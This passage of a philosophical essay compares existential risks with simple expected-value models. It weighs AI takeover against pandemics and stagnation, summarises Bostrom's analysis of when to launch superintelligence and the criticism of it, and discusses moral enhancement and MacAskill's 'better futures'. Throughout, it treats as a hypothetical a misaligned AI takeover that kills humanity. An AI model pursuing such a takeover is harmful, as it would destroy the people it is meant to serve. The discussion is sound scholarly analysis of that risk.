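With about 8 billion people alive, the pandemic's 2 per cent chance of killing everyone means 160 million expected deaths, and the takeover's 10 per cent chance means 800 million. By this count the takeover is five times as bad, whatever *s* is, because the number of deaths doesn't depend on what the successors go on to achieve or feel. The standstill kills nobody early, so it drops out of the ranking. Anyone with an equivalence view, on which extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens, should rank the risks roughly like this.

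If *s* is 0, takeover is five times as bad as the pandemic on both the total view and the count of deaths. If *s* is 0.95, the two comparisons differ by a factor of twenty. The 800 million expected deaths would be reason enough to work against takeover, even without settling whether machines could be worthy heirs. Someone who wants to give takeover a *low* priority, however, needs a confident view about successors and also has to explain why the deaths count for so little.

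### When nobody knows *s*

In the model, only the average value of *s* matters. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the machines' future would be worth 1 and a 20 per cent chance that it would be worth nothing, the average is 0.8, and takeover ties with the pandemic just as it would if *s* were certainly 0.8.

An average can depend heavily on unlikely outcomes. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that the machines' future would be worth 0.95, but sees a 5 per cent chance of suffering so vast that it would be worth −10. The average falls to about 0.4, and the expected loss from takeover rises to about 0.06, three times the pandemic's. So takeover isn't necessarily a minor risk, even for someone who is nearly certain that the machines would be happy.

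The average should also be taken over the futures that would follow if machines killed everyone, not the futures of whatever artificial minds people might choose to build. Machines willing to kill 8 billion people have shown that they care little about other minds, and they might treat the minds they create no better. This is not conclusive, because the descendants of conquerors are sometimes decent, but it is a reason to expect less of such machines than of artificial offspring whom people had raised with care. Even an enthusiast for successors should therefore probably use a lower *s* for takeovers.

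Learning more about *s* would have some value. For example, an agency may have to choose between halving the pandemic risk and halving the takeover risk, and think *s* equally likely to be 0 or 1. Halving the pandemic risk gains 0.01. Halving the takeover risk gains 0.05 if *s* is 0 and nothing if it is 1, an average of 0.025, so the agency should halve the takeover risk. If it could learn *s* beforehand, it would halve the pandemic risk instead whenever *s* was 1, and its average gain would rise to 0.03. The extra 0.005 is half the gain from halving the pandemic risk, though nobody yet has a test for *s*.

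The model has another fault that more research would not fix. When *s* is 1, it assigns zero expected loss to a takeover in which everyone alive is murdered. Lowering *s* could account for the deaths but not for McMahan's constraint against killing people, because *s* measures only the result.

One way to respect the constraint is to rule out policies that impose a serious chance of death on people who have not agreed to it, and use expected losses only to choose among the rest. But nearly every policy imposes some risk, including vaccine research, which requires laboratories to handle dangerous viruses. Somebody would have to decide how much risk is too much, and people would argue about that figure as well.

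### Ten million years for one percentage point

The model so far leaves out time. If an excellent future is possible, every year before it begins is a loss, so it might seem that everybody ought to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars, each able to power 10⁴² computer operations a second. If simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, there could be 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts a century, each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Even with only biological humans, ten billion around each star, the loss is over ten trillion potential lives a second.

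Bostrom nevertheless concludes that someone who accepts the total view should put safety before speed. Delay removes a little of the future, while extinction removes all of it. If the future could last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk costs 1 per cent of that, or ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he says that a reduction of one point would be worth a delay of *over* ten million. (Many writers now use "astronomical waste" for the cost of never expanding into space, rather than the cost of expanding late, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* explains.)

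A high value of *s* barely changes this conclusion. At 0.95, an extra percentage point of takeover risk is still as bad as 500,000 years of delay. Accepting that extra point to save ten years would be right only if *s* exceeded 0.999999. Someone who holds the total view and gives *s* a high value may therefore worry more about pandemics than about takeover, but has almost no reason to rush unless the machines would do at least as well as we would.

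Waiting is also dangerous, because people could die in a pandemic in the meantime. If the 2 per cent risk is spread over a century, each year of waiting adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the takeover risk by more than 0.02 points when *s* is 0, or by more than 0.4 points when *s* is 0.95. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of waiting against the danger of launching in much the same way, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found it worrying that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

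### The people who would die waiting

Even unselfish people can have reason to be impatient if they hold a person-affecting view, because they care about everyone now alive, and everyone now alive is ageing. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that on such a view, sudden extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut an average of about 40 years from each existing life, which he compared in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought there was at least a 1 per cent chance that some people then living would survive to enjoy an enormously better future. A person-affecting utilitarian would want them to get there, and so would have to weigh speed against safety. The same concern led Bostrom to remark in 2002 that a smooth transition eighty years away could be a disaster for people now alive, though he allowed an exception if most of them had themselves frozen and could be revived.

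In 2026, he made this case at length. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence not to Russian roulette but to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing. Everyone's yearly risk of death would then be that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

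(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Most of this startling tolerance comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Launching now or never are not the only choices, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. In his basic model, the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

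Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if people launch today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly risk of death now (1/40), and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

With the invented 10 per cent risk of takeover, and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the expression comes to 0.54, so the best time to launch is today. Waiting a year would lower the risk by one percentage point, but about 2.5 per cent of people would die in that time and miss their chance of 1,400 more years of life. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best delay is about nine years, after which the launch would still have a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

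This formula omits *s* because the happiness of machines does not compensate the people they kill. On the person-affecting view, a takeover by flourishing machines is therefore as bad as one by unconscious machines. The view still permits a much higher chance of either than the total view does, because it gives weight to the people who would die of old age as well as those whom machines might kill, but none to the generations who would otherwise have followed.

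Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting longer, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life. But it can favour launching sooner if life after superintelligence is also much better, not just longer. He also argues that giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay, because people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

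His most practical suggestion is to develop the capability quickly and then wait for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he considers the best course in many of his scenarios and sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can learn far more about a system's dangers once they have the system itself. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months after that point, fairly rapid progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. If tests keep failing, the wait should be longer.

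Bostrom also says that a pause could do harm by driving research underground or into the military, or by becoming a permanent ban. A permanent ban would replace a risk of takeover with a risk of standstill. In the invented model, a pause that removed four points of takeover risk but added three points of standstill risk would be worthwhile if *s* and *c* were both 0, but a mistake if *s* were 0.5 and *c* were still 0. He says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

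### Whose gamble?

The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that this disclaimer is enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that most people's preferences are nothing like the ones in the model. He thinks few would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people also care about future generations, whom the analysis leaves out. Bostrom says he has left the impersonal analysis for later, but according to the introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, it might never get done. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for having published the other half first.

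Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. A defender of speed can answer that people who die while the world deliberates have not consented to the delay. That is true, but the two cases differ because a company that launches a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is imposing a new danger on people. Under most moral traditions, that needs a stronger justification than failing to provide a cure that does not yet exist.

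According to a footnote in Bostrom's paper, the risk can be treated as the expected share of people who die at launch. A 97 per cent chance that everyone dies would then be no worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, and the first is worse still for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because it will probably leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom says only that life expectancy would go up, not that people ought to accept a 97 per cent risk, but the comparison shows that life expectancy is a poor guide to whether a gamble is permissible.

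In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit made a related criticism that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children, the world not ending, and perhaps living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth, but that it might be one faction in a "moral parliament", in which several theories have a vote, so it is worth knowing what it implies. This is a good defence of the exercise but a weaker defence of conclusions phrased as advice to humanity, because the parliament might also include the total view, on which reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

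Another commenter pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, since machines, or the few people who controlled them, might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If the misery of servitude were as intense as the happiness of success, a small chance of it would make little difference to Bostrom's calculations. If it were ten times as intense and lasted as long, a one in ten chance of it would outweigh a nine in ten chance of success.

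### Enhancement as protection

Bostrom observes that if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing drastically, people could more easily wait decades for safer AI, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. By his formula, if the yearly risk of death fell by nine-tenths and safety progress stayed the same, the best delay in the invented example of a 10 per cent risk would rise from nothing to about 17 years, and the risk at launch would fall below 2 per cent. Research on ageing, an old transhumanist cause, could therefore reduce the danger of replacement by machines, though Bostrom warns that progress has been slow and that it would be hard to get treatments to the whole world.

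More intelligent people might also be better at preventing disasters. Bostrom recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the eventual transition to it. But intelligence is also useful to people with bad intentions, which worries the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu.

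In a 2008 paper and a later book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu argue that human moral feelings evolved for life in small groups, where nobody could kill more than a few people. We care most about those near us, and our concern does not grow with the number of victims. It has also become much easier to do enormous harm than to do an equal amount of good. A handful of states gained the power to destroy the world in the middle of the twentieth century, and a great many individuals may gain it in this century through biological weapons or other technologies. Improving people's intelligence by drugs or genetic changes would speed up science and so give more people access to such weapons. Persson and Savulescu conclude that we urgently need *moral enhancement*, which would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, by biomedical means if safe ones can be found.

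Invented figures can illustrate their worry. Suppose a million people have the means to kill everyone, and each has a one in a hundred million chance of doing so in any year. The yearly risk is about 1 per cent, and the risk over a century is about 63 per cent. If a treatment removed nine-tenths of the danger, the risk over a century would fall to roughly 10 per cent. However, the people most likely to commit mass murder are also likely to refuse the treatment. If those who refused accounted for half the danger, and the treatment removed nine-tenths of the danger from everyone else, the risk over a century would still be about 42 per cent.

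A voluntary programme would thus miss many of the people it most needed to reach, and a compulsory one would need somebody to run it. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014) argues that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu believe, any rules they draw up before the treatment will reflect their deficiencies, while treating people before there are any rules would be reckless. The project may still be possible, since flawed people have set up fair courts and later improved them. But a worldwide programme that altered everyone's motives might remove the wish to correct its mistakes.

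In *Better living through chemistry*, Robert Sparrow discusses Savulescu and Persson's imaginary "God machine", which would intervene only when somebody chose to do something immoral. He argues that people could be unfree even if it never intervened in their own lives, because they would be living under someone else's power. He also thinks that any technology able to shape people's behaviour is much more likely to be used for ill than for good.

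If Sparrow is right, moral enhancement could reduce one existential risk by adding to another. Suppose it cut the pandemic risk in the first model from 2 to 1 per cent, but gave whoever controlled it the means to stop all further change, and so raised the risk of a standstill from 5 to 7 per cent. It would do more harm than good if *c* were below 0.5. (A tyranny that made people miserable would be worse than the peaceful standstill, so its *c* might well be negative.)

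The bioethicist John Harris objected that delaying other enhancements until people have become morally better would also delay discoveries that could save lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend his objection, arguing that the delay could hold up moral enhancement itself. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, had similarly argued that nobody yet knows how to make people reliably kinder by biomedical means, and that cleverer scientists may be the ones who find out. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants moral enhancement to come strictly before cognitive enhancement. It does not refute Persson and Savulescu's more modest point that greater intelligence is not automatically protective, and that its effect on risk depends on what the more intelligent people want.

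### Making survival worth more

All the calculations so far set the value of the human future at 1, which assumes that survival is enough to make it excellent. The philosopher William MacAskill questions this assumption in a series of essays published in August 2025. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) distinguishes "Surviving", which means avoiding futures of roughly zero value, from "Flourishing", which means making the futures in which we survive as good as possible.

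*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. As an illustration, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) puts S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent of the best feasible future, which gives an expected value of 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Keeping the same risk of catastrophe but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

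Nobody can do either of those things, so small improvements are a better guide. One more percentage point of survival adds 0.001, and one more point of flourishing adds 0.008. If gaining a point of flourishing is eight times as hard, the two are equally good uses of effort. MacAskill thinks that flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem but probably the less tractable one, and concludes that the two have roughly similar priority. The low tractability is a serious difficulty, because people who want a flourishing future have to predict which of today's choices will still matter in a thousand years and whether their effects will be good or bad, whereas people who work on pandemics know what protective equipment and early warning systems are for.

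MacAskill counts a takeover by misaligned AI as a failure to survive, alongside extinction, which amounts to setting *s* near 0. Someone who expected the machines to flourish would have to count many takeovers as survival, and would get different values of S and F from the same facts. Conversely, if *c* is near 0, a comfortable standstill would count as a failure to "survive" in this sense, even if people lived contentedly for a million years.

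The essays also bear on how to set *s*, because *s* is the value of the machines' future as a fraction of the value of ours. Suppose the machines would achieve 5 per cent of the best feasible future. If humans would have achieved all of it, *s* is 0.05, but if humans would have achieved only 10 per cent, *s* is 0.5. Someone who expects very little of the machines can therefore still see a takeover as a modest loss if they are also pessimistic about what humans would do with the future.

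Improving the human future therefore also strengthens the case for protecting it. If people could raise the value of their own future from 10 to 50 per cent of the best possible, the loss from a takeover by those same machines would rise from 5 percentage points to 45. The expected number of deaths from a takeover would still be 800 million, however well or badly the survivors would have used the future.
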